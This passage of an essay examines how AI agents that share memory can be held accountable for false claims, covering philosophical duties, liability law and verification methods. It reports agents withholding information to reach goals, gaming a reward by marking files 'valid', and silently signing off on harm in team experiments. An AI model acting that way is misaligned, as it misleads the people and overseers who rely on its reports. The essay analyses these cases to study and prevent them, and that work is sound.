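Some claims, such as "supplier S is the best choice", can't be checked against a register. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) suggests asking how much the circumstances could reasonably vary before the recommendation was no longer supported. If supplier S is the best choice only when delivery can take two months, the grounds are weaker than if it is the best choice on any likely schedule. The agent could then be held accountable for overstating the range of circumstances in which its recommendation holds, even if nobody can ever establish which supplier was best.

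### Answering to another agent

The one asking for grounds may also be an agent. Cranefield and Oren want agents to be able to take either side of the exchange Bovens described, giving an account or questioning and judging one.

To account for its claims later, an agent has to record what it knew at each decision, which options it considered and what happened, before it knows what it will be asked. The agent that might question it has to decide whether an inquiry is worthwhile. In Cranefield and Oren's example, a late taxi may not justify one unless the passenger missed an expensive flight. They also recommend judging performance against an acceptable standard instead of the best possible result. By that measure, a research agent that searched the official register would not be at fault for missing a notice in an obscure trade bulletin.

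*From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) gives such exchanges a fixed form. Agents label each message as one of 14 kinds, and a challenged agent is expected to defend, refine or update its claim, or concede. Prakash tested this on 45 tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The method beat unstructured debate on non-routine tasks and did best on problems where each agent held only part of the relevant information. But it used about 62 times as many tokens as a single agent, and the single agent produced better work overall. Full questioning may be justified before a large order, but for most claims, asking for a link and a date would have to be enough.

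Accountability can also create new work long after the inquiry ends. Cranefield and Oren compare this risk to universities responding to past mistakes by demanding more and more paperwork from their staff. If one lapsed certificate led the manufacturer to require three confirmations for every supplier, the extra checks might cost more than the useless parts did.

### When silence is a fault

The duties so far concern claims that an agent has made. Suppose an auditing agent that has never written anything about supplier S learns that the certificate has lapsed. The auditing agent has said nothing false, but the purchasing agent is about to make an expensive mistake that the auditing agent could prevent.

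An agent's duty to speak is clearest when it made the original claim. If the research agent learns of the lapse after writing its entry and says nothing, others will keep relying on what it wrote. For the auditing agent, the case for disclosure is strong if it knows that someone is about to rely on the false claim, the news would change their decision, passing it on is easy, and nobody is entitled to keep it confidential. The case is much weaker if the agent only has a fact that someone might find useful.

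Marchal and colleagues warn that agents may also learn to withhold information deliberately because doing so helps them reach their goals. They suggest training that penalises an agent for succeeding by misleading a person or another agent.

A general duty to share would produce a lot of noise. If 50 agents each learn 20 facts a day and send every fact to the other 49, they exchange 50 × 20 × 49 = 49,000 messages a day. If one fact in 20 contradicts a claim in the shared memory that three other agents have read, a duty to notify only those readers would produce 50 × 1 × 3 = 150 messages a day. That duty would require a record of which agents have read each claim.

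That record also creates a privacy risk. Marchal and colleagues note that data tracing who wrote what could be used for surveillance, and a log of who read what carries the same risk. Cranefield and Oren raise a related problem with agents that work for several parties. The auditing agent may have learned of the lapse from another client's confidential files. It could send only a warning to check the register again, which reveals less than a full explanation but still lets the reader infer that something is wrong.

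### Teams in which nobody owns the problem

Agents may also keep quiet about a problem because it lies outside their assigned task. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, made up of a manager and eight coders running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases (the safety goal) and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average (the business goal). Treating a patient cost $4,000, so no program could meet both goals, and the researchers looked at which one each program favoured. They ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times.

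The teams' programs caught fewer cases, by 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 with two versions of Claude Opus, but only 1 and 5 points with the two less capable models. Another model read the transcripts to see whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing cases, or tried to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the average gap. This is a statistical association, because the researchers did not control the behaviours.

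They then had the manager name one coder as safety lead, who was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. The table shows the average improvement over an ordinary team, in percentage points. The second task was to build a news recommender that had to limit misinformation.

| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
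| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead worked well on the sepsis program, but on the recommender its effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole program's safety did not reliably help on the sepsis task, and neither did having agents review each other's work. These results favour giving each claim a named owner over telling all agents to care about accuracy.

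However, the experiment is only indirect evidence about accountability for information. Srinivasan and colleagues measured how well the programs worked, not whether the agents' reports were true. They used only Claude models, and no agent faced a penalty. The safety lead also had the power to fix what it found, so naming an owner without that power may achieve less.

The closest parallel to withheld information is "silent passthrough", in which an agent sees the harm, says nothing and signs off. A duty to disclose would apply here, but its reach would be limited because, in ordinary teams, at least one agent noticed harm in only about 27% of runs on the sepsis task and 7% on the recommender. In the other runs, no agent had noticed any harm to report, so a duty to check would matter more than a duty to disclose.

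### Can something without beliefs make a claim?

A language model may have no beliefs, and if so, it is odd to ask it to justify them. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) treats conversation with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe and compares learning from one to learning from a scientific instrument. On that view, the research agent's entry is like a reading on a gauge, and people recalibrate or replace a faulty gauge rather than ask it for reasons.

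Hinchman's theory makes the difficulty worse, because it holds that a speaker who tells someone something intends the listener to gain a reason to believe it by recognising that intention. If agents have no such intentions, they cannot tell anyone anything in Hinchman's sense. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) finds serious reasons both for and against thinking that chatbots make assertions.

The best reply is to base the duties on something other than belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes descriptive accounts of assertion from normative ones, which make norms essential to the practice. Brandom's requirement can work as a norm of this kind. The system attributes each entry to an agent, lets others challenge it, and removes it if the agent cannot produce grounds. These steps are observable and don't depend on what the agent believes. The philosopher Neri Marsili similarly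 argues that machine statements satisfy some conceptions of assertion more fully than others.

This reply gives up part of the original idea. If the research agent had no intentions, it did not betray the purchasing agent, and there is nobody to resent. The duties become rules that operators adopt because they are useful, so those rules have to produce better results than recalibrating the gauge. Agents have an advantage over gauges here because they can often supply a source when asked.

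### Answers without punishment

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, accept that some language models produce statements whose function is to describe the world. They argue that this is not enough for assertion, which is a social practice with rules, because a participant must be open to sanctions from those it deals with. In their view, even models that developers have trained to be correct fail this condition. An agent could give excellent grounds whenever asked and still face no sanction for being wrong.

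In *Meta-Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) replies that an AI system can be accountable if it is committed strongly enough to the relevant norms. The proposed test is whether the system adapts its strategy when its internal constraints change, so that it still performs as well as its resources allow. For example, an operator could cut the research agent's token budget and see whether it finds a way to check certificates with fewer tokens or just stops checking. Passing would be a good reason to rely on the agent, but it would not give anyone a remedy if the agent later failed.

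Cranefield and Oren cite the political scientist Jonathan Fox, who calls an institution's accountability "soft" if others can make it answer and "hard" if they can also impose sanctions or obtain compensation. The four duties provide soft accountability, which can still expose a missing source, get the entry corrected and show the operator what to change. If an agent gives poor answers, an operator can also stop it from writing to the shared memory.

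None of this covers the cost of the useless parts. Butlin and Viebahn also discuss "proxy assertions", which an AI system generates on behalf of a person. If the research agent's entry was a proxy assertion, the claim was its operator's, and the operator should give the grounds for it and cover the loss.

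## The case for holding only people and companies answerable

If an agent's statements are its operator's statements, there may be no need to hold the agent accountable for them. On this view, the research agent is a tool, and the manufacturer should seek the cost of the useless parts from the company that ran it.

Suppose now that a data company runs the research agent, a briefing service runs the summarising agent, and the manufacturer runs the purchasing agent. The bad order costs the manufacturer $50,000.

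### Money, incentives and control

US law already leans towards the instrument view. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a guide by the law firm Dickinson Wright, notes that the Restatement (Third) of Agency treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The Restatements are the American Law Institute's influential summaries of US common law. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said at a congressional panel, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company" (Keith, *Panel*, 2026).

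In practice, a court can order the data company to pay $50,000, whereas the research agent has no account to pay from. The prospect of paying also gives the company a reason to prevent the next mistake. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. If 2% of certificates have lapsed and each bad order costs $50,000, an unchecked claim carries an expected loss of 0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000. A company that expects to bear that loss will spend $1 to search the register.

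This incentive depends on the company having to pay. If only one false claim in 2,000 leads to a payment, skipping the check costs the company 50 cents on average, and the $1 search is no longer worth it.

People also control the choices that make an agent reliable or unreliable. Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, traces responsibility through five layers of these choices, according to *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* in The Brighter Side of News. The layers are the system's objective, its training, the way a business deploys it, the user's instructions, and care after release. If the research agent wrote "valid" because that closed the file, someone had chosen to reward closed files. Someone also let it write to the shared memory without attaching a source. Hilbert argues that people remain responsible for known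 kinds of failure even if they can't predict every output.

Blaming the agent could let the people and companies behind it escape responsibility. An operator could run a careless agent, shut it down after the first complaint, keep the earnings and start another agent.

One legal difficulty comes from respondeat superior, the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that the rule applies only if the employee committed a tort, a civil wrong such as negligence. An agent with no legal duties cannot commit a tort, so the rule would not make its operator liable. Defenders of the instrument view can reply that the operator itself made the false statement. But the manufacturer would then have to show that the data company itself was careless, for instance in how it tested the agent, and one careless lookup by the agent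 might not be enough.

Strict liability would remove that burden, because the operator would pay even if it had taken reasonable precautions. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes the choice between strict liability and negligence as a core dispute. Strict liability seems too harsh as a general rule for information. The data company would have to pay even when the official register was wrong, and it might respond by sharing less.

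### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false statement involved Air Canada. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused to pay.

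In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages. It applied the tort of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. The table compares the tribunal's findings with the manufacturer's position.

| The claimant must show | Moffatt | The lapsed certificate |
|---|---|---|
| A duty of care | Moffatt was Air Canada's customer | Clear if the manufacturer pays the data company, doubtful if it found the entry in a public store |
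| An untrue, inaccurate or misleading statement | The chatbot misstated the refund policy | The certificate had lapsed |
| Negligence | Air Canada did not take reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy | The agent took the word of a brochure, and the company had no check to catch this |
| Reasonable reliance | Moffatt had no reason to trust one page over another | Open to dispute, since the register takes a second to search |
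| Resulting loss | The difference in fares | Parts that the manufacturer cannot use |

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal considered the chatbot just part of the website, and Air Canada responsible for everything on it.

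The ruling is a weak precedent. In an email headed *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the law scholar Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada also argued its case poorly. It told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and it relied on contract terms without producing them. An operator with test records and a copy of its contract might have done better.

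### Who may claim to have relied

A false statement can reach many more people than its author expected, so courts limit who can sue over it. The classic US case is *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). Accountants had certified the balance sheet of an insolvent company, and a lender that relied on the balance sheet lost money. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim because it feared exposing accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

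Section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts is somewhat broader. It generally protects people the speaker means to guide, and people to whom the speaker knows the recipient will pass the information, if they relied on it in the kind of transaction the speaker had in mind. If the data company writes to a shared memory that it knows the manufacturer's buyers use, the manufacturer is probably in this group. An unknown company whose agent reads the research agent's post on an open forum probably is not.

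This limit matters more for agents than for accountants, because software can copy an entry to thousands of readers at almost no cost. Without the limit, one wrong line about supplier S could bankrupt the data company, but the limit also means that many of the companies misled by that line will recover nothing.

### What an operator knows

The manufacturer's case would be much stronger if the data company knew about the lapse. Suppose another of the data company's agents had read a notice of the lapse a week before the research agent wrote "valid".

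If both were human employees, section 5.03 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency would help the manufacturer. Under this rule, an employer is treated as knowing what an employee knows if it is material to the employee's duties. The rule has exceptions for employees who are acting against the employer or who owe someone else a duty of confidentiality. US courts have not settled how far they may combine what separate employees know, though a federal appeals court allowed it in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987).

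But if a program is only an instrument, it is not an agent in the legal sense and has no knowledge to pass on to the data company. Under this view, the company is responsible for what its software writes, but it is unclear whether the company knows what the software has read.

Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a simpler version of this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, automated trades went through at about 250 times the market price. The exchange argued that the trader who profited must have known the price was a mistake. The trading program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input, so the majority asked what its programmer had known when he wrote it. That test works badly for a language model, because its programmers probably knew nothing about supplier S when they built it.

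It would be more sensible to treat the stored notice like a letter in the data company's files and ask whether a careful company would have connected it with the later claim. The manufacturer would have to accept the same rule. If its own auditing agent had read about the lapse, the manufacturer could hardly say it had reasonably trusted the briefing. The confidentiality exception might protect it if the agent had learned of the lapse from another client's private files.

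### Contracts between operators

Companies can settle many of these questions in advance by contract. How much a contract can settle depends on who governs the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes three situations. When one organisation runs every agent, it can change any of them, and it has no other party to sue. When several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, none of them can fix the whole system alone. Open environments have no central authority, and an agent may deal with unknown parties.

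Contracts are most useful in the shared environment. The data company could promise to base every certificate claim on a register search less than a day old, to keep a record of the search, and to tell known readers promptly about any error. Some would place similar duties on agents, but here a company owes them and a court can enforce them. The contract could also treat the research agent's entries as the data company's own statements, and the purchasing agent's use of them as the manufacturer's reliance.

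But the stronger party often writes the contract. The law firm Dickinson Wright describes a large AI provider whose updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

A chain of contracts can also keep most of a loss from reaching the company that caused it. Suppose the manufacturer has a contract only with the briefing service, and that contract limits damages to a year's fees of $6,000. The manufacturer recovers $6,000 of its $50,000 loss, and the briefing service can then try to recover that $6,000 from the data company. The data company made the original mistake, but under these contracts it pays at most 12% of the loss.

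Legislatures could forbid some of these terms. A model product liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, would void any contract between businesses that shifts a frontier AI developer's liability to others. The bill would not affect the cap in this example, because neither the data company nor the briefing service is a frontier developer.

### Rulings and bills since 2024

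Courts have since reached different results on false statements by AI systems. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued because ChatGPT had given a journalist false information that a lawsuit accused the host of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI because the company had warned users that ChatGPT made mistakes, the journalist had not believed the statement, and the host had not shown negligence. That year, a Hamburg court ordered Elon Musk's company xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about the funding of Campact, a German campaign group.

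These disputes were about reputation, where the law differs from that on negligent misrepresentation. Still, the warning in the Georgia case is a concern for anyone who hopes to use liability between agents. An operator could easily attach "may contain errors" to every entry in a shared memory. If that were enough to defeat a claim, operators would have little reason to check the entries. A court could avoid this by giving little weight to a general warning when the operator sells the information for people to act on.

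New laws may not help much with false claims, because most current proposals address other harms. The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which three members of the US House of Representatives released in December 2026, has the broadest liability clause. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. An agent that breaks into a company's server clearly acts against a third party, but it is less clear that an agent does so by writing a false line in a shared memory that a stranger later reads. Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start.

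Several other proposals would also affect who pays.

- The draft CLAIM Act from Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- The AI Agent Accountability Act covers hacking. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would reach operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, and developers who fail to take reasonable safeguards.
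- The AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. Companies that deploy a system could ask a court to dismiss the claim against them if the developer is available and solvent, as The National Law Review notes.
- A bill in Illinois goes the other way. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would limit developers' liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that they publish safety protocols and transparency reports.

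The emphasis on developers fits the certificate example poorly. If the data company told its agent to trust brochures, the firm that trained the underlying model had little to do with the mistake. A rule that makes the manufacturer pursue the developer first could let the careless data company escape responsibility.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but that experts doubt existing US law covers agents that go rogue. In Europe, the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive left gaps that Jahangir (2026) discusses with a member of the European Parliament in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, but it compensates only natural persons, so the manufacturer could not claim under it.

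### When the listener is another company's agent

Moffatt read the chatbot's answer, believed it and bought a ticket. Perhaps no human at the manufacturer read the entry or the briefing before the order went out, so the data company could argue that nobody relied on its statement.

This argument should fail if courts apply the instrument view to both sides. If the research agent's words are the data company's words, then the purchasing agent's use of them is the manufacturer's use. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, similarly lets two programs form a binding contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The manufacturer is therefore probably bound by its order, and it would be unfair to enforce the order while denying that the manufacturer relied on anything when placing it.

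Reliance may be easier to prove for an agent than for a person. An investigator could run the purchasing agent again without the false entry and see whether it still places the order. This works only if the manufacturer kept the same model version and the other text the agent read. The investigator may also need several runs, because a language model's output can vary.

It is harder to say whether the reliance was reasonable. The tribunal in Moffatt's case saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a company's website against another. But the purchasing agent works for a business and could have checked an independent register, so a court might expect more of it than of a grieving passenger. In many places, the court could reduce the damages to reflect the manufacturer's share of the fault. If the court put that share at 40%, the manufacturer would recover $30,000 of its $50,000.

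Summaries make it harder to say whose statement was false. Suppose the research agent correctly writes "certificate on file, expiry date not confirmed". One agent shortens this to "certificate on file", a second writes "S is certified", and a third writes "S meets all safety requirements". The data company's entry was true. The third agent's statement was false, but that agent can point to a summary that supported most of it. The agent that left out the warning about the expiry date arguably did the most damage, although what it wrote was accurate.

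Agents from different companies may work together without any person having chosen the combination. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, gives the example of an agent from company X that hands a task to one from company Y, which calls one from company Z. The existing frameworks she discusses assume that a human authorised a particular AI system and that its developer can be found. The product liability doctrine for component parts assumes that the components are static.

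### When there is nobody to sue

Eric Alston, a law professor at the University of Wyoming, argues that civil liability will fail for some agents however much legislatures reform it. Solum (2026) published the abstract of his paper in *Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents*. A lawsuit ends in an order to pay money, so it needs a defendant whom the court can identify and who can pay. Alston says a lawsuit can fail when the harm emerges from the interaction of many agents, each of which did nothing wrong on its own, as with the three summaries. It can also fail when the person behind the agent is anonymous, out of money, or beyond the court's jurisdiction.

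For agents that present both problems, Alston proposes penalties that operators fund in advance. An agent would need a credential to enter a marketplace or other venue, and would get one only after someone had posted a bond. The venue would hold the money, take it automatically when a defined event occurred, and exclude the agent by cancelling its credential. Payments could also cover diffuse harm to third parties. Blockchain networks and some high-volume commercial venues already use parts of this design.

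Alston would extend bonds to some operators that a court can identify, such as companies with very little capital. A bond takes effect at once, has mechanical terms, and draws on resources the agent itself controls. Alston thinks such a penalty affects an optimising agent's calculations more directly than the distant threat of a lawsuit. That depends on whether agents built on language models respond to penalties at all. The size of the bond is a separate problem, and Alston declines to name an ideal bond because agents would adapt to whatever rule a venue chose.

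The proposal suits the case of the anonymous operator better than the case of the three summaries. A venue could take a bond automatically if an agent wrote "valid" on a day when the register showed a lapse. It is much harder to write a rule that detects when a series of reasonable summaries has become misleading, and harder still to decide whose bond to take.

### Making operators identifiable

Those who hold only people and companies answerable can reply that anonymity is a choice that the law could forbid. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) treats disclosure of who is behind an agent as a basic need of the third parties that deal with it. A proposal in AI Frontiers would give each agent a profile and have a neutral third party hold the sensitive details about its principal, to be released through due process of law if the agent's actions caused harm. The proposal needs no new legislation and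 could start with existing technical standards.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the AI LEAD Act, the bill would require a foreign developer to name someone in the United States to receive legal papers before making its system available there. The Attorney General would publish a register of these representatives and could ask a court to stop a developer that had not named one.

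This reply is strong when the operator is anonymous, because bonds also need a gatekeeper to enforce them. A venue that can turn away agents without a bond can also turn away agents without a named operator. Neither rule works on an agent that doesn't need the venue. Broughel makes the same objection to capital requirements for AI agents, because they work only on agents that depend on lawful infrastructure.

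Identifying the responsible company does not guarantee payment, however. If the data company turns out to be a shell with $500 in the bank, or a foreign firm that would cost $80,000 to pursue over a $50,000 loss, the manufacturer is no better off for knowing who it is. In these cases a bond or compulsory insurance can provide a source of payment.

Names alone are also not enough to divide the loss from the three summaries. One way to divide it comes from the Future of Life Institute's model bill, which would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable. If that rule applied to the operators in this example, the manufacturer could collect the full $50,000 from any company that shared the fault, without having to work out which summary caused the loss. The companies would then divide the cost according to what each had contributed to the loss. But the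 richest company would often pay first and might never recover the others' shares, so a careful company with money would have good reason to keep its agents out of shared memories.

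## The case for checking claims instead of relying on their source

Many of these legal disputes would not arise if the purchasing agent could check for itself whether supplier S's certificate had lapsed. On this third view, whoever writes a claim should attach what a reader needs to test it, and the reader should accept the claim only if the test succeeds. Even a careless agent, or an anonymous one with no money, could then be a useful source. People already treat mathematical proofs this way, since a reader who can follow a proof doesn't need to know who wrote it.

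### Signatures

The research agent signs its message digitally with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. If someone later changes "lapsed" to "valid", the check fails. But a false statement also passes the check if nobody has changed it since it was signed.

If the research agent signs the claim "supplier S holds a valid safety certificate", the purchasing agent learns only that the research agent made it. If the certifier signs a digital certificate with an expiry date, the purchasing agent can check the signature and the date itself. It still has to trust the certifier, but not the agents that passed the file along.

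*Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes a system for checking claims about agents' permissions, which has been running since March 2026. An issuer signs a credential stating what an agent may do, and anyone with the issuer's public key can check it without asking a central service. Every credential must expire, and it can include an address for checking whether the issuer has revoked it. If that address does not respond, the system treats the check as failed. A certifier could issue safety certificates in the same form.

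### Provenance and stored evidence

When no authority has signed a claim, the next best thing is a provenance record. If the briefing linked to the research agent's entry, and the entry linked to the register page, the purchasing agent would see that both texts came from the same source. But the record shows only where the author claims to have got the information, and the author may have misread the page or never opened it.

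Storing the evidence lets readers compare a claim with the page it came from. The agent saves a copy of the page together with its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content. If anyone alters the copy, it will no longer match the hash. Readers still can't be sure the saved page is genuine unless the register signed it or they can fetch the original.

Farley (2026), in *Knowledge Units for Multi-Model Deliberation*, combines hashes and signatures in an internet draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the body that sets internet standards. A Knowledge Unit records how several language models answered one question, in three rounds:

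1. Each model answers without seeing the others' answers.
2. The models read all the answers under neutral labels, such as "Response A", and criticise them. At least one model has to challenge the emerging consensus.
3. A further program sorts the points into agreed, disputed and uncertain, without adding claims of its own.

The system signs every response and combines the signatures into a single hash, so nobody can alter or drop a response unnoticed. It then labels the level of agreement as unanimous, strong, split or divergent.

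All this documents a procedure, which can still produce a false result. If every model had read the same misleading brochure, they could all agree that S is certified, and the record would be correctly signed but false. The draft describes consensus among models as "evidence, not proof". It recommends including a model with a different training background, which may help with shared biases but wouldn't help if all the models relied on the same bad source. Readers also have to trust the service that runs the process and signs the final hash, because it could invent the models' answers unless the model providers sign them.

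Knowledge Units also go out of date. A unit becomes stale when its freshness period ends (90 days by default) or when a source's hash no longer matches. Both rules can miss the lapsed certificate. Suppose the unit dates from 1 March and the certificate expires on 10 May. The unit would stay active until 30 May, and the hash would still match because a page reading "valid until 10 May" does not change when the certificate expires. Whoever creates the unit should therefore set its freshness date to the certificate's expiry date.

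### Results that others can recompute

If the research agent writes "S delivered 4% of its orders late" and attaches the delivery log, any reader can repeat the calculation instead of trusting the agent's arithmetic. The reader still has to trust that the log is accurate.

Kroehl applies this idea to groups whose members distrust each other, such as a consortium of companies that has agreed on admission rules. Someone has to establish whether the group meets the agreed conditions, and whoever does so becomes a new authority that the members have to trust. Kroehl calls this the oracle problem. The proposed solution is to publish the data and the formula so that every member can compute the answer. In the version for a test network, the answer is positive only if all five of these conditions hold:

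- At least 31 days have passed since the organisers fixed the thresholds, and nobody has lodged a valid objection.
- At least 11 companies have passed a filter against fake identities.
- The companies form at least three independent clusters.
- No company has more than 10% of the voting weight.
- No cluster has more than 34% of the voting weight.

The formula uses the record of who endorses whom to group companies with largely the same endorsements into clusters. Twelve equal companies in three clusters of four would pass, with 8.3% of the weight in each company and 33.3% in each cluster. If the endorsements led the formula to merge two of those clusters, the group would fail, because it would have only two clusters and the larger would hold 67% of the weight.

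Recomputation ensures that everyone gets the same answer from the same data, but that answer will be wrong if the data include a false endorsement. The protocol can show whether a group met its own conditions, but not whether a member's claim about supplier S is true. It is also at an early stage. Kroehl reports that the calculation can run on a test network, but the registry holds only dozens of agents and parts of the production system are unfinished.

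Recomputation works best for calculations and database queries. A reader can't confirm a briefing by asking a language model to write it again, because the wording may change from run to run and the model may repeat its mistakes.

### Withdrawing a claim and everything built on it

Some checks find an error only after other agents have used the claim. Someone then has to correct the research agent's entry and also find every conclusion that relied on it. To address this problem, Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system in 1979, a program that records the reasons for each claim and withdraws the claim when those reasons fail.

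The table applies this to the certificate example.

| Claim | Reasons recorded for it |
|---|---|
| S holds a valid certificate | The research agent's report |
| S is eligible | S holds a valid certificate **and** S can deliver on time |
| Order from S | S is eligible |
| S's parts are strong enough | S holds a valid certificate **or** the parts passed the manufacturer's own test |

Shapiro (1998), in *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*, explains how a withdrawal proceeds. The system labels the research agent's report "out", meaning no longer believed, and follows the links forward. The certificate claim goes out because it had no other support. "S is eligible" needed both of its reasons, so it goes out too, and the order loses its justification. The claim about strength stays "in" because the manufacturer's own test still supports it. The claim that S can deliver on time never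 depended on the certificate, so it doesn't change.

The software can't undo an order that has already gone out, but it can alert a buyer, who may still have time to cancel.

Doyle's system also ruled out circular support. The purchasing agent's note that the certificate was in order rests on the certificate claim, so the note cannot support that claim once the report is gone. The same rule would stop several documents from supporting an invented register entry by citing one another.

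Following long chains of reasons can be slow. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, instead labels each claim with the smallest sets of starting assumptions that are enough to derive it. Write R for the research agent's report, D for on-time delivery and T for the manufacturer's test. The labels are:

- valid certificate: {R}
- eligible: {R, D}
- order: {R, D}
- strong enough: {R} or {T}

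To withdraw R, the system disregards every set that contains it. Of the four, only "strong enough" survives, because it still has a set left. The purchasing agent could also have seen from the labels that the entry and the copied briefing came from a single report, since both would carry the label {R}.

De Kleer's method can also handle contradictions without stopping all other work. Suppose an auditing agent reports that the certificate has lapsed, and call this report A. The system records that R and A conflict and rejects only conclusions that depend on both, so purchases from other suppliers can continue.

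The system does not decide which report is false. Shapiro describes one program that shows the user all the statements that might be false and lets the user choose. The related theory of belief revision aims to lose as little information as possible, which suggests dropping the report with the fewest claims built on it. Here, that rule would make the system discard A, the correct warning, because three claims depend entirely on R and none yet depends on A. Searching the register again would be better.

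### Dependency records in agents' memories

Current agent memories mostly lack this ability. According to *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026), a popular system, Mem0, overwrites or deletes conflicting entries, while another, Zep, marks one link at a time as outdated and does not re-examine the facts that depend on it. *Always-On Agents* classified 435 works and found that research also focuses more on storing and retrieving information than on repairing or withdrawing it.

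*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures the harm from relying on a remembered conclusion without rechecking it. In its simulated conversations, an agent verifies items such as software libraries and remembers which ones passed. A library might pass because it uses a component signed with a valid key. Many sessions later, a user mentions that someone has revoked the key, but doesn't name the library. Later still, a user asks the agent to publish the library. The agent's memory that the library passed was correct when the agent wrote it, but the reason it passed no longer holds.

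An agent whose memory stored facts separately published 62% of the items that had failed because of something they depended on. When the records it retrieved contained nothing about the failed part and it decided from memory alone, it published 645 of 657 such items. A more capable model would not have solved this, because the retrieved text would have been the same if nothing had failed.

The researchers' system, Tether, gives each "passed" record a list of the exact versions it depends on. Before the agent sees the record, software traces these dependencies through the entire memory. If any of them has failed or has a newer version, the record appears as unsettled, and the agent can check the item again. With Tether, the agent published 0.3% of the items with failed dependencies and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Discarding every "passed" record after any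 failure was just as safe but took 32% more checks than Tether.

These results depend on the agent recording the right links. When the dependencies appeared in different sessions from the test results, Tether's failure rate rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%. Information is often separated like this in real workplaces. For example, the rule that only certified suppliers are eligible may be in a policy document that the research agent never opened.

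Once the dependencies between claims are known, following them is easy. The program in *Grounded Continuation* (2026) took less than a microsecond to find the claims affected by a withdrawal, and found all of them in two tests that supplied the correct dependencies. Discovering the dependencies in ordinary text is much harder. *TRACE* (2026) uses language models to propose dependencies and then check them against the original observations. For example, a change of destination should cancel a travel plan, but a later conversation about trains shouldn't. This method may miss some dependencies, according to the paper.

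A log of everything an agent read is simpler to keep, but *MemShift* (2026) points out that it only approximates what a claim depends on. If the purchasing agent read 50 entries and used two, a system relying on the log would reopen the order whenever any of the 50 changed. Needless withdrawals are a problem because language models can't reliably regenerate what they wrote, whereas software build tools can discard outdated files freely because rebuilding them always gives the same result.

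Withdrawn claims are worth keeping as history. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, give each memory one of four states: active, needs verification, historical only, or superseded. The system always keeps the original text, so an investigator could see what the purchasing agent had read on the day of the order. People supplied the dependency links in this study, so it does not show that agents can find them.

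### Governed Shared Memory

In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) describe building several of these controls into MemClaw, a commercial memory service for teams of agents. They designed it to prevent four failures and tested for each one on the live service.

| Failure | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised leakage: an agent reads an entry meant for others | Each entry has a scope, such as one agent, a team or the whole organisation | An agent could open another team's entry if it had the entry's ID. After a fix, 0 of 36 attempts succeeded |
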